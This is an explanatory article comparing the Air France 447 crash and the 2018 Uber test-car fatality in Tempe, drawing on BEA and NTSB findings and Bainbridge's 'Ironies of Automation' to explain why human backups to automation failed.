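# Air France 447 and the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: two accidents in which the human backup failed

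## The human backup and the two accidents in outline

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic Ocean, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the last minutes in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air, which the onboard computers use to calculate airspeed. The speed readings stopped agreeing, and at 2:10 a.m. UTC the autopilot disconnected. Two copilots had to take over, because the captain had gone to rest about eight minutes earlier. The copilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed some 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A pilot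 recovers from a stall by lowering the nose. The crew never recognised the stall, even after the captain came back, and the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted by Uber with an automated driving system, the software and sensors that did all the driving along routes mapped in advance. A vehicle operator employed by Uber sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene. According to the official US investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software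 kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

### What a human backup has to do

A human backup, also called the fallback, is the person expected to take over when automation fails or meets conditions it cannot handle. Every automated system has a design envelope, the range of conditions it was built for, whether or not its makers wrote that range down. Outside that range, safety depends on the backup. The A330's autopilot needed airspeed readings that agreed, and Uber's software did not account for people crossing a road outside a crosswalk.

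The backup must notice that there is a problem, understand what it is, and act correctly in the time left. The BEA describes an airline crew's task in nearly the same terms. The crew should detect the anomaly, make sense of it, rearrange their priorities and take the corresponding action, all within the time expected by the people who certified the aircraft. These steps don't always happen in order, and the BEA acknowledges that a crew must hold the aircraft steady before they have worked out what is wrong. But each step still depends on the others. A pilot who misreads the situation may act promptly and make it worse, and a driver who notices a hazard one second too late can't avoid it even if they identify it correctly.

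The BEA lists the conditions that give a crew a good chance of managing all this. The signs of trouble must be strong enough to interrupt what the crew is doing and credible enough for them to believe. The instruments must allow a quick first diagnosis, or special training must make up for what they leave out. Crews need to have rehearsed the immediate actions until they can do them by reflex, without first working out what has failed. Nothing else in the cockpit should suggest a different course of action. The designer, the airline and the regulator have to meet most of these conditions long before the flight.

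The human backup failed at a different step in each accident. The copilots of Flight 447 noticed at once that something had happened, and 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected one of them said "we've lost the speeds", but they did not understand what the loss meant or what to do about it. In Tempe the operator did not notice Herzberg until almost no time remained. The copilots also had much longer to respond. The A330 left its flight envelope, the range of speeds and attitudes in which it can fly normally, within a minute of the disconnection. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver in Tempe would have had between two and four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding.

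Much depends on how the backup learns that they are needed. Some automation sounds an alarm when it hands over control. When the A330's autopilot disconnects, for example, a warning sounds, so the pilots know that they are now flying the aircraft. In other designs, the automation keeps operating without an alert when it makes a mistake, and the supervisor has to notice the mistake themselves.

Uber's test cars sounded an alert before leaving the mapped area, or at the moment the system disengaged because a sensor had failed. One of these alerts sounded 19 minutes before the crash, and the operator took manual control three seconds later. This is a single instance, and nothing in the record suggests that she had to avoid anything. But Uber relied on the operator to notice a hazard in the road that the software had misjudged. Even when the software determined, 1.2 seconds before impact, that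 a collision was imminent, it delayed braking for one second and gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

The gap has a cause beyond Uber's choices. An alarm can sound only if the automation can detect its own trouble. A dead sensor is easy to detect, but it is much harder to detect that the software is misinterpreting data from a working sensor, because by the software's own measures nothing has gone wrong. Uber's system logged no sensor or system failure at any point in the trip. An unprompted human observer is worth most in such cases but also gets the least help in them.

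An alarm makes people notice a problem but does little more. The warning in the A330 signalled that the autopilot had disconnected. No message on the cockpit displays clearly indicated that the computers had found the airspeeds inconsistent, so the pilots had to work that out themselves.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The best-known explanation of why this role is so hard to fill comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving the operator with the tasks that the designer "cannot think how to automate". These tend to be the rare and difficult cases, and nobody has chosen them because people are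 good at them. Automation therefore removes the easy parts of the job, along with the practice that made the hard parts manageable.

Bainbridge divided the operator's remaining work into taking over and monitoring. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, making the process swing around its target. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may now be an inexperienced one. His clumsy corrections add to his workload and make it hard to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from his last input. Something is usually already wrong when he takes over, so he needs to be more skilled and less busy than average at that point.

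The same goes for knowledge. People recall quickly what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching does not replace. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. In manual plants, they would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do so and must make decisions with minimal information.

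Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge took laboratory studies of vigilance, above all Norman Mackworth's from 1950, to show that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore watch for unlikely faults, and then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. The traditional remedy of making operators keep a log does not work well, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. She also argued that if a company installed the computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, no person can check those decisions in real time. The operator can at most judge whether they look acceptable.

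Bainbridge still saw a use for human backups, and the remedies she proposed depend on how much time there is. If a failure develops within seconds, she held, the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. In slower failures, operators can "buy time" with responses they have practised repeatedly on a realistic simulator. Her example of a system that people must stabilise because they cannot simply switch it off was an aircraft. Training has limits, since no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, and written procedures cannot cover everything. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the system to provide intelligence. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need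 a person to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

The paper is five pages long. It draws on other people's studies and gives no figures for how fast skills decay or how often takeovers fail, so it explains a pattern but not how large the effect is in any particular cockpit or car. It is still well regarded. Barry Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, credits it with predicting concerns that later led to incidents and accidents. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the idea to the usual remedies. It argues that training, procedures and better design mostly treat human variability as something to control, although few of them would work without people's capacity to adapt.

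The two accidents fit different halves of Bainbridge's argument, though neither fits perfectly. Flight 447 illustrates the problem of taking over, but Bainbridge described skills that fade, whereas the BEA found that the copilots had never had in-flight training in hand-flying or the unreliable airspeed procedure at high altitude. This is closer to her worry about the next generation. Tempe illustrates the problem of monitoring, since the operator had the skill to drive and the NTSB ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors. However, the vigilance studies are about motivated people whose attention slips despite their efforts, and a person streaming a television show has stopped making the effort. Bainbridge's reasoning makes that behaviour easier to expect, but she did not write about it directly.

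### The two investigations and their evidence

The BEA (Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses), the French authority for civil aviation safety investigations, led the Air France 447 investigation because the A330 was registered in France and crashed in international waters. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US federal agency that investigates aviation, rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents. Both agencies investigate to prevent further accidents and leave guilt and liability to the courts. The BEA states that it does not apportion blame or liability. The NTSB's regulations describe its investigations as fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages.

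They word their conclusions differently, and this affects how people remember the accidents. The BEA writes that the accident "resulted from the following succession of events" and lists six, beginning with the inconsistent airspeeds. The other five concern the crew:

- control inputs that destabilised the flight path
- the failure to connect the lost speeds with the right procedure
- the late recognition that the aircraft was off its path, and too small a correction
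- the failure to identify the approaching stall
- the failure to diagnose the stall itself

In a second list, the BEA attributes these events to training, cockpit displays, the design of the warnings and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents. It does not rank the items.

The NTSB does rank causes. Its reports first give a "probable cause", the formal statement of why the accident happened, and then the contributing factors. For Tempe, the probable cause is the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. Next come the contributing factors of Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency (people's tendency to monitor a system less closely when it has worked reliably so far). Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of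 testing come last. A reader who stops after the first sentence will think one distracted employee caused the crash, although most of the NTSB's findings are about her employer. The order is a convention of the agency's reports and does not apportion guilt.

For almost two years the BEA had no recorders. Three search campaigns in 2009 and 2010 failed. A fourth, using autonomous underwater vehicles with sonar, found the wreckage on 2 April 2011 at a depth of 3,900 metres, and a salvage team raised both recorders in early May. The flight data recorder yielded about 1,300 parameters and the voice recorder two hours of cockpit sound. The data recorder stored the airspeed shown on the left-hand display and on the standby instrument, but not on the right-hand display, where the pilot flying sat, so investigators had to reconstruct what he saw. Once the recordings were available, the BEA set up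 a human factors group that included pilots, a doctor and a specialist in cognitive science. The group asked whether a different crew in the same situation would have responded in the same way. The answer affects what should be changed, because replacing or retraining one crew does not correct a response that most crews would share.

The NTSB had more evidence from the start. Uber supplied video from cameras facing the road and one facing the operator, along with the driving system's logs, which give the car's speed and the software's interpretation of the scene to a tenth of a second. Uber was under investigation, so its data call for some caution, but Volvo's own modules had recorded many of the same movements of the car, and investigators found the two sets consistent. The inward-facing camera did not show the phone in use, but records from the streaming services showed that the operator's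 account had been streaming from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The crash happened at 9:58. Investigators could also interview the operator. She said that she had been attending to the car's tablet computer just before the impact, but the tablet's log showed no interaction at that time.

The evidence is therefore strongest on different steps in the two cases. In Tempe, the camera recorded the timing of each of the operator's glances, so there is little doubt about when she could have noticed anything. No instrument recorded where the pilots of Flight 447 were looking. Investigators knew what the pilots said and how they moved the controls, but had to infer from this what they understood.

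## Air France 447: why three pilots did not recover

The fault that returned control to the crew was brief. According to the BEA, the left-hand airspeed display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 and the right-hand display for 61 at most. The engines kept running and the flight controls responded to the pilots' inputs all the way down. The loss of reliable airspeed readings explains why the pilots had to take over, but the left-hand display was working again almost four minutes before the aircraft hit the sea. The rest of the explanation is what the crew did during the first minute and why nobody corrected it.

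### The captain's rest

From about 1:35 a.m. UTC the flight was nearing the intertropical convergence zone, a belt of storms around the equator. The copilot in the right-hand seat was the pilot flying, who handles the controls. He wanted to climb above the clouds and kept bringing it up. Unusually warm air limited how high the aircraft could go, so he considered asking for 36,000 feet, which is not a standard level in that direction according to the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation. The BEA heard some anxiety in his insistence. The captain, who had crossed the zone many times, preferred to wait and deal with turbulence as it came, and he never gave the copilot a clear answer.

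At about 1:55 the captain woke the second copilot, who was to take his seat. The captain stayed for a briefing of about two minutes, in which the pilot flying told the second copilot that they were in the cloud layer, that more turbulence lay ahead and that they could not climb much for the moment. The captain left no instructions for crossing the storms and did not say in front of both men which of them was replacing him. He had implied that it was the pilot flying, who was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, 807 of them on type. The second copilot, now the pilot not flying, was 37, held a managerial post at the airline's operations centre and had 6,547 flying hours. His 4,479 hours on type were more than twice the captain's 1,747.

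The rules allowed the captain to rest when he did, and most Air France captains chose the same period. The BEA found that his handover omitted nothing that would have changed what followed. But the investigators questioned the timing, since waiting until the aircraft was through the storms would have delayed his rest by only about fifteen minutes. They also thought that his departure left the pilot flying responsible for the flight and still worried about the weather. Authority in the cockpit then shifted to the more experienced copilot without either man acknowledging it.

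At 2:08 the pilot not flying adjusted the weather radar and suggested going left. The crew turned 12 degrees, slowed towards Mach 0.80 and switched on the engine anti-icing.

### Forty-six seconds from disconnection to stall warning

The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 and the pilot flying said "I have the controls". A gust was already rolling the aircraft to the right, and its bank reached 8.4 degrees within two seconds. The pilot moved the stick from side to side, almost from stop to stop, which kept the aircraft rocking. He also pulled back, raising the nose from about 2.5 degrees above the horizon in the cruise to 11 degrees in ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute.

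Turbulence did not cause the climb. The BEA simulated the aircraft's movements and found that the disturbances were light. If the pilot had not touched the stick, the aircraft would have gradually rolled further, but its pitch and altitude would hardly have changed.

An aircraft that climbs faster than its engines can sustain turns speed into height. A short calculation shows how much speed a climb of 3,000 feet uses up (author's arithmetic, not a BEA figure). Suppose that thrust only balances drag, so that the energy of motion and the energy of height add up to a constant. Then

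v₂² = v₁² − 2gh

where v₁ and v₂ are the true airspeeds before and after the climb, g is 9.81 metres per second squared and h is the height gained. At Mach 0.80 in that night's air, v₁ was roughly 240 metres a second, and 3,000 feet is 914 metres. So v₂² is about 57,600 − 17,900 = 39,700, and v₂ is about 199. The climb costs roughly 40 metres a second, a sixth of the aircraft's speed.

The displayed speed fell further, from about 275 knots before the icing to 185 near the top of the climb. Part of the drop came from the thinner air, which makes an airspeed indicator read lower at the same true speed. The engines also began the climb at 84% of their rated fan speed, when level flight needed 95%. The crew had just slowed down, and the thrust locked at that setting when the automatic control disconnected. The raised nose added drag.

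The pilot not flying noticed the climb. At 2:10:27, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, he twice told his colleague to go back down. The pilot flying agreed and pushed the nose forward. The rate of climb dropped from 7,000 to 700 feet a minute, according to the BEA's interim summary, *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), but the aircraft did not begin to descend. By 2:10:49 its pitch was back to about 6 degrees and the rolling was under control. The pilot not flying probably took this to mean that his colleague would finish the correction. He returned to the fault and started calling the captain.

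At 2:10:51, 46 seconds after the disconnection, a synthetic voice began repeating "stall" and continued without a break for 54 seconds. The pilot flying set full thrust and pulled back again. Neither copilot mentioned the warning. About two seconds after it began, the airframe started to shake, and by 2:10:57 the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, had reached 10 degrees. Airbus test pilots who later flew a similar aircraft at that angle judged the shaking strong enough to deter a pilot from continuing. The aircraft climbed past the height at which its engines could maintain its speed, and after that the pilots could have recovered only by lowering the nose.

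The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet, with its pitch and angle of attack both at 16 degrees. While the pilot flying held the stick back, the automatic trim moved the horizontal tail surface from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed until the end of the flight. By about 2:11:06 the last faulty display had recovered and all three airspeeds agreed. The crew had correct readings for more than half a minute during the stall but did not act on them.

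### The fall

At about 2:11:32 the pilot flying said he had no control of the aircraft at all. His colleague called out "controls to the left", pressed the button that gives one stick priority over the other and pushed his own stick fully left. The pilot flying took priority back almost at once without saying anything, and the BEA could not explain why. Both men were trying to level the wings, so the exchange did not correct the raised nose.

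The captain came back to the cockpit at 2:11:42. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, but because it had climbed while he was away, it was close to the altitude at which he had left it. The angle of attack was above 40 degrees, while the nose pointed no more than 15 degrees above the horizon. The copilots told him that they had lost control, did not understand and had tried everything. They did not describe the sequence of events, and in the urgency of the moment he did not ask. A few seconds after he entered, the measured speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped.

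At 2:12:02 the pilot flying said he had no more displays. The engines were at idle. About fifteen seconds later he pushed the nose down, the angle of attack decreased and the stall warning started again. The warning came on ten times in all after the long period when it had sounded continuously. At 2:13:32 the pilot flying announced they were about to pass 10,000 feet. About fifteen seconds later both copilots moved their sticks at the same time, and the pilot flying told the other to take the controls. The ground-proximity alarm sounded at 2:14:17. Eleven seconds later the aircraft hit the sea with its nose 16 degrees up, descending at 10,912 feet a minute and moving forward at only 107 knots.

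It is uncertain how late the captain could still have helped. The BEA thought that by about 2:12, as the aircraft fell through 31,500 feet, only an extremely purposeful crew who understood the situation well could perhaps have recovered. On that estimate, he had less than half a minute after returning to the cockpit, and neither colleague could tell him what had happened.

### What the crew saw and heard

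A330 pilots learn to consult a central screen, the ECAM, once they have the flight path under control, because it normally lists failures and what to do about them. On this flight it showed that the autopilot and automatic thrust were off and that the controls were in alternate law, a reduced mode without automatic protection against stalling, but it did not name the speed fault that had caused these changes. It also displayed a maximum speed but no minimum, which the BEA thought could make a crew fear flying too fast and raise the nose to slow down. The messages changed quickly as the computers reordered them by priority, and the pilot not flying read them out in fragments.

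He then tried to fix the right-hand speed display by switching it to the third set of sensors. That set was still blocked, while the probe that normally supplied the display had just cleared or was about to, so the pilot flying saw a false speed for longer.

The flight director caused a different problem by signalling a climb. Its two green crossbars, in the middle of each pilot's main display, show which way to steer. They disappear when the computers lack two consistent sets of readings and return automatically when the readings agree. The investigators recalculated what the bars had shown. Between 2:10:08 and 2:10:47 the bars vanished and returned four times. Before the icing they had guided the aircraft to hold its altitude. When they returned at 2:10:26 they signalled a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and from 2:10:42 a climb of 1,400. A line of text at the top of the display showed the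 change of mode, but neither pilot called it out. The bars were visible and signalled a climb from 2:10:47 to 2:11:40, which covers most of the continuous stall warning.

The BEA thought that the flight directors became more credible when their bars returned, since a pilot could reasonably assume that bars on the screen were valid. Following them could have led to a pitch of about 12.5 degrees, the same figure that pilots memorise for a stall warning just after take-off. The recorded pitch stayed close to the bars, on average slightly above them, which is consistent with a pilot following them but does not prove it. The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching the flight directors off, but the crew never started it.

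The stall warning depended on the airspeed readings. By design, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and without a valid angle they gave no warning. An airliner in normal flight never goes that slowly. In the deep stall, the air met the probes at such a steep angle that the measured speed dropped below the limit, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. Lowering the nose restored the readings and triggered the warning again, and pulling back stopped it. On at least two occasions the pilot flying reacted to the returning warning by pulling back.

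The crew had few other cues to correct that impression. The A330 did not display the angle of attack to its pilots. A red and black strip normally marks the stall speed on the airspeed scale, but the computers could not calculate that speed without reliable airspeed readings. In alternate law, the pilot also does not have to pull harder on the stick as the aircraft slows, so he lacked a physical sign of an approaching stall that most other aircraft give. Each pilot has a small stick at his side, which the other cannot easily see, especially at night.

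Noise made the pilots' task harder. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning. At 2:10:47 one of the pilots pressed a lit amber button, possibly to stop the sound, but the button that would have stopped it was the unlit one next to it.

### Surprise, separate plans and the unanswered warning

The BEA's human factors group first considered a crew's state of mind in cruise. Little changes from one minute to the next, the autopilot rarely fails, and pilots think mostly about weather and fuel. A sudden alarm would surprise anyone in that position, and the group considered this crew's surprise normal. The pilot flying was already tense about the storms, which helps explain why he moved the stick so hard.

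Part of his first input may also have been an attempt to regain height that the aircraft had not lost, because the blocked probe had made his altitude reading drop by about 330 feet. The investigators could not explain why he kept pulling back. They ruled out a badly adjusted seat, and a check of the controls during taxiing in Rio had shown that he did not pull back by accident when he moved the stick sideways. He may have been focused on the rolling, more or less consciously carrying out the climb he had wanted earlier, or attracted by clear sky above the cloud, among other possibilities, but the investigators had no evidence to choose between these explanations.

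Both copilots said within seconds that they had lost the speed readings, but they did not agree on a plan. Each worked on his own task and told the other too little about it. Neither called for the applicable procedure, in which the crew sets a known pitch and thrust to keep the aircraft safe without a speed reading. The pilot flying never said what height or pitch he was aiming for. His colleague told him to descend but gave no figure, then went back to diagnosing the fault before the correction was complete.

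The pilots never mention the stall warning on the recording, and the BEA offered two kinds of explanation. They may not have noticed the warning. Experiments have found that people under a heavy workload can fail to register an alarm, particularly a rare one, and that they tend to trust their eyes when sight and hearing conflict. Or the pilots may have heard the warning and not believed it. Two brief stall warnings had sounded just after the autopilot disconnected, then stopped. Crews in earlier incidents with iced probes had also mostly dismissed such warnings, and many pilots believed that this type of aircraft could not stall, which is roughly true until its protections are lost.

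If the pilot flying disbelieved the stall warning, he may have thought he was flying too fast. He could have mistaken the shaking for the vibration that pilots associate with excessive speed, although they never experience flight beyond the maximum speed in training. An arrow on his display also showed the speed increasing at about the time the warning began, because the computer treated the clearing of the probe as acceleration. About 51 seconds into the warning, he said he had the impression "we have speed", then closed the throttles and tried to extend the speedbrakes. But he had first applied full thrust, which is appropriate for a stall and not an overspeed. This suggests that he heard the warning but could not decide what it meant. There is no comparable evidence about the pilot not flying, who was by then absorbed in calling the captain.

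### What the pilots had practised

The BEA's training records show that all three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed during the 2008–2009 training season. The pilot flying had done it only four months before the accident.

| | Captain | Pilot not flying | Pilot flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable airspeed | 1997, in a session that included a study of flight at 35,000 feet; 2008–2009 season | 2008–2009 season | 2008–2009 season |
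| Stall and low speed | Stall from level flight at 33,000 feet (A300); stall and recovery, then a low-speed demonstration (A320) | Shaking near the stall in alternate law (A320) | Shaking near the stall in alternate law, then recognising an approach to stall (A320) |

The entries make the copilots look better prepared than they were. The airspeed exercise took place at low altitude and produced no fault messages, so the pilots saw only that their airspeed readings disagreed. Over the Atlantic they faced a screen of messages that did not mention speed, and the situation barely resembled the session they remembered. The title of the emergency drill also caused trouble, because crews were to use the drill only if the fault "dangerously affected" the flight, and pilots generally associated that condition with the risk of hitting terrain.

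Stall training had similar gaps. The copilots' simulator exercises took place at around 10,000 feet, where a pilot sees the speed fall a long way before the stall warning sounds. At 35,000 feet, the normal cruise angle of attack is already close to the angle that triggers the warning. Trainees also knew when the warning was coming and had their response ready, so it did not surprise them. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that pilots typically learned to respond to a low-altitude stall warning by applying full thrust while holding the nose up. The pilot flying did nearly the same thing at 37,500 feet, where the engines had little thrust to spare.

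The copilots lacked practice hand-flying at cruising altitude, and routine flights gave them no chance to get it. Air France's manual explained the physics of high-altitude flight in 38 pages, with real cases, but reading about the narrow margins there is a poor substitute for experiencing them. The BEA took the climb as a sign that the pilots had not absorbed this material.

Judging by his training record, the captain was the best prepared of the three for what happened. He had practised a stall at 33,000 feet and studied flight at 35,000, but he was out of the cockpit the whole time recovery was straightforward.

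### Airmanship, instruments or training

One reading of the accident is that the pilots failed at basic flying, and a good deal of evidence supports it. Student pilots learn to recover from a stall in their first few hours, and the pilot flying also held a glider licence. The aircraft would have stayed near its altitude if he had left the stick alone. The left-hand speed display was correct again 31 seconds after the disconnection, and the pilot not flying could have seen from it that they had lost about 50 knots. An internal Air France safety review, carried out after several events and accidents, had found that some long-haul pilots had poor flying skills and that general aeronautical knowledge had declined.

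The case against the individual pilot is strongest on the climb and weak on almost everything else. The BEA judged that other crews would have been just as surprised, would not have called for the emergency drill and would probably have ignored the first, brief stall warning. It made no such finding about the sustained pull on the stick that caused the climb. In the earlier incidents it studied, crews had stayed fairly close to their flight path.

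The instruments, which another reading blames for the accident, can explain only part of it because of the timing. The pilot flying began to pull back while the flight director bars were disappearing, so the bars cannot have started the climb. They explain much better why he raised the nose again at 2:10:51, when the aircraft was almost steady, because they had been back on his display for four seconds and were pointing slightly upwards. The reversed behaviour of the stall warning, which many accounts emphasise, did not cause the stall, because it began after 2:11:45, when the aircraft was already in a deep stall. It may have ruined the captain's chance of working out the problem, and it discouraged the one correct input.

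Training explains more of the sequence than either of these, including the rough handling, the failure to recognise the fault, the use of a low-altitude remedy and the disbelief in the warning. It is less able to explain the exchange at 2:10:27, when the pilot not flying said that they should descend and the pilot flying agreed. The crew had the right idea and partly carried it out, but they lacked a precise target, such as a pitch angle that both could check. The procedure would have given them one. Better training might have led them to use it, though the BEA doubted that a simulator could reproduce every form the fault can take.

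Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2016) reject the question of which individual failed. In *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure*, they reanalysed the flight using distributed situation awareness. Situation awareness usually means a person's grasp of what is going on around them, but they attribute it to the pilots and the equipment together. In their account, no one has to know everything, as long as each piece of information reaches whoever needs it when they need it. They call these exchanges of information transactions, and they hold that an investigator should look for the ones that failed or never took place.

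Analysts extracted concepts such as "turbulence" and "flight level", and the links between them, from the BEA's analysis and a translation of the cockpit recording. They drew one network for the period before the autopilot disconnected, one for the copilots' response and one for the time after the captain's return. They then listed the information that the investigators said the crew or the cockpit systems should have had but did not. A third analyst repeated the coding independently and agreed on 91% of the concepts present and 75% of those missing. Salmon and colleagues concluded that awareness had been lost across the crew, cockpit and aircraft systems as a whole, not by the pilots alone. They worry that if investigators locate the failure in the pilots' minds, the remedy will be to retrain or punish pilots.

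The study adds no new evidence about the flight, because its networks come from the BEA's own account and include its guesses about what the pilots understood. The agreement between analysts shows that they read the document in similar ways, but doesn't test whether the document is right. The criticism also applies only partly to the BEA, whose recommendations covered cockpit displays, certification and oversight of the airline as well as training. The concept of situation awareness is also disputed. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker had objected to blaming accidents on "loss of situation awareness". *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), by the same three authors, replied that his objection applies only if awareness is something an individual has and loses.

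Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik, in *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits* (2017), studied the flight as organisation theorists, asking why very safe industries still have accidents. A summary of the research, Work in Progress' *The limits of almost totally safe systems* (2017), notes that accident rates in such industries are very low but remarkably persistent, and presents the last minutes of Flight 447 as a case of human thinking interacting with system design. This is close to Bainbridge's final irony, which concerns automation that rarely needs a person to step in. A better pilot or a better display would not entirely remove that difficulty.

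The idea of failed transactions is most useful when it identifies specific information that one part of the cockpit had and another lacked. For example, the computers had rejected the airspeeds, but the crew received no message about this. The most harmful omission was probably the position of the right-hand stick. In Salmon and colleagues' timeline, the pilot flying told the captain at 2:13:40 that he had been holding the stick back the whole time. The pilot not flying then took control and pushed the nose down. By then the aircraft was below 10,000 feet, with less than fifty seconds before impact.

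## Other flights with iced sensors: crews that kept control and one that did not

Before Flight 447, other crews flying the A330 and its four-engined relative, the A340, had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed normally. The BEA studied a group of these flights to learn what the pilots had done when iced probes left them to fly the aircraft themselves. The pilots kept their aircraft safe, but not by the method that the aircraft's certification relied on.

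### Thirteen flights on the A330 and A340

The investigators chose 13 events for which they had a crew report, recorded flight data and the list of faults that the aircraft's maintenance computer produces after a flight. Air France and Qatar Airways supplied four each, TAM of Brazil and Air Caraïbes Atlantique two each, and Northwest Airlines one. The investigators also interviewed some of the crews. They left out other known events, about 40 according to FlightGlobal, because they lacked information about them.

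All 13 aircraft were in cloud between 34,000 and 39,000 feet, in unstable air with strong storm activity. The crews had seen nothing significant on the weather radar along their chosen path, although they had identified active storms nearby or below. The longest continuous loss of valid speed that a crew coped with lasted 3 minutes and 20 seconds, compared with at most 61 seconds on the worst-affected display of Flight 447.

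| What happened | Flights out of 13 |
|---|---|
| The autopilot disconnected | 13 |
| The controls stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight | 12 |
| The stall warning sounded | 9 |
| The crew re-engaged an autopilot during the event | 7 |
| The crew deliberately descended | 5 |
| The crew did not identify the fault as unreliable airspeed | 4 |
| The crew visibly applied the unreliable airspeed procedure | 0 |
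| The aircraft left its flight envelope | 0 |

Apart from deliberate descents of up to 3,500 feet, the aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. The pilots put the flight path first, either keeping the nose at its cruise angle or descending to gain a wider margin from the stall. The five crews that descended did so after stall warnings, which was the right direction to go. The BEA attributed the warnings to turbulence at cruising speed in alternate law and traced only one to a distinct movement of the controls, so in most of these flights the warning did not mean that a pilot was flying the aircraft into a stall.

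Pilots memorise the first stage of the procedure, which begins with switching off the autopilot, the flight directors and the automatic thrust. They then set a fixed pitch and thrust, which at cruising altitude means 5 degrees nose-up and climb power. In the second stage they look up more exact values in a table and work out which airspeed source is wrong. The BEA found no sign of either stage in the recordings or the crews' accounts. The flight director bars came back by themselves, which suggests that nobody had switched them off. Nobody tried to set 5 degrees of pitch, and the thrust stayed locked at its last setting for long periods, though a crew following the procedure would have reset it by hand.

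The condition that the fault must endanger the flight explains some of this, since pilots holding their altitude can reasonably decide that it doesn't. But Airbus's version still required those pilots to switch off the automatic systems and use the table. Air France had split the procedure in two, and a crew that skipped the emergency part got no reminder to switch anything off. The BEA also compared accounts from 17 similar events, two of which were among the 13. Some crews could not decide which procedure to use with so many warnings showing, and others saw no use in this one.

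Holding the cruise attitude usually worked, partly because the thrust stayed locked at its existing setting when the automatic thrust disconnected. If that was a normal cruise setting, a pilot who kept the nose steady already had a suitable combination of pitch and thrust without consulting a table. The BEA warned that this combination becomes unsuitable if the engines are at low power at that moment. Flight 447's engines were at low power, although the pilot's climb did far more harm than the missing thrust.

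The investigators left the most alarming of the earlier flights out of the 13 because they had no crew report for it. On 12 November 2003, a TAM A330-200 lost at least two probes to ice at 36,000 feet. Both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose rose by 8 degrees. The stall warning sounded several times as they pulled, and they responded by pushing the nose down hard. Over four minutes, the nose reached 13 degrees above the horizon and the angle of attack reached 10 degrees. The force on the aircraft swung between nearly twice its weight and slightly less than zero, yet its altitude changed by less than 600 feet. The incident began much like Flight 447's, including the pull on the stick. The clearest difference is that these pilots responded to the stall warning by lowering the nose.

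### Northwest flight 8

On 23 June 2009, three weeks after the loss of Flight 447, a Northwest A330 with 217 people on board was flying from Hong Kong to Tokyo at 39,000 feet. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Factual Report*, the pilots knew about the storms and kept adjusting the tilt of their radar to see them more fully. The main storm cell appeared to be about 25 miles north of their path. The aircraft then entered thin high cloud with light turbulence, followed by rain and hail.

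The captain's airspeed reading dropped from about 245 knots to 110. Within a second the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected and the stall warning sounded briefly. Turbulence had probably triggered the warning by momentarily raising the angle of attack. The pilots saw all three airspeed readings fluctuate. They reported flying by pitch and power, as their checklists required, until the readings recovered. The aircraft strayed less than 150 feet from its assigned altitude. After about 35 seconds the crew could re-engage the autopilot, and they turned further away from the storm.

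About a minute and 45 seconds after the first failure, the airspeed readings began to fluctuate again and the autopilot disconnected a second time. The captain's reading was unreliable for about three minutes, and the standby reading dropped to 110 knots for about 30 seconds. The aircraft climbed about 250 feet and came back down. The crew re-engaged the autopilot once the standby reading had recovered, and landed normally at Narita.

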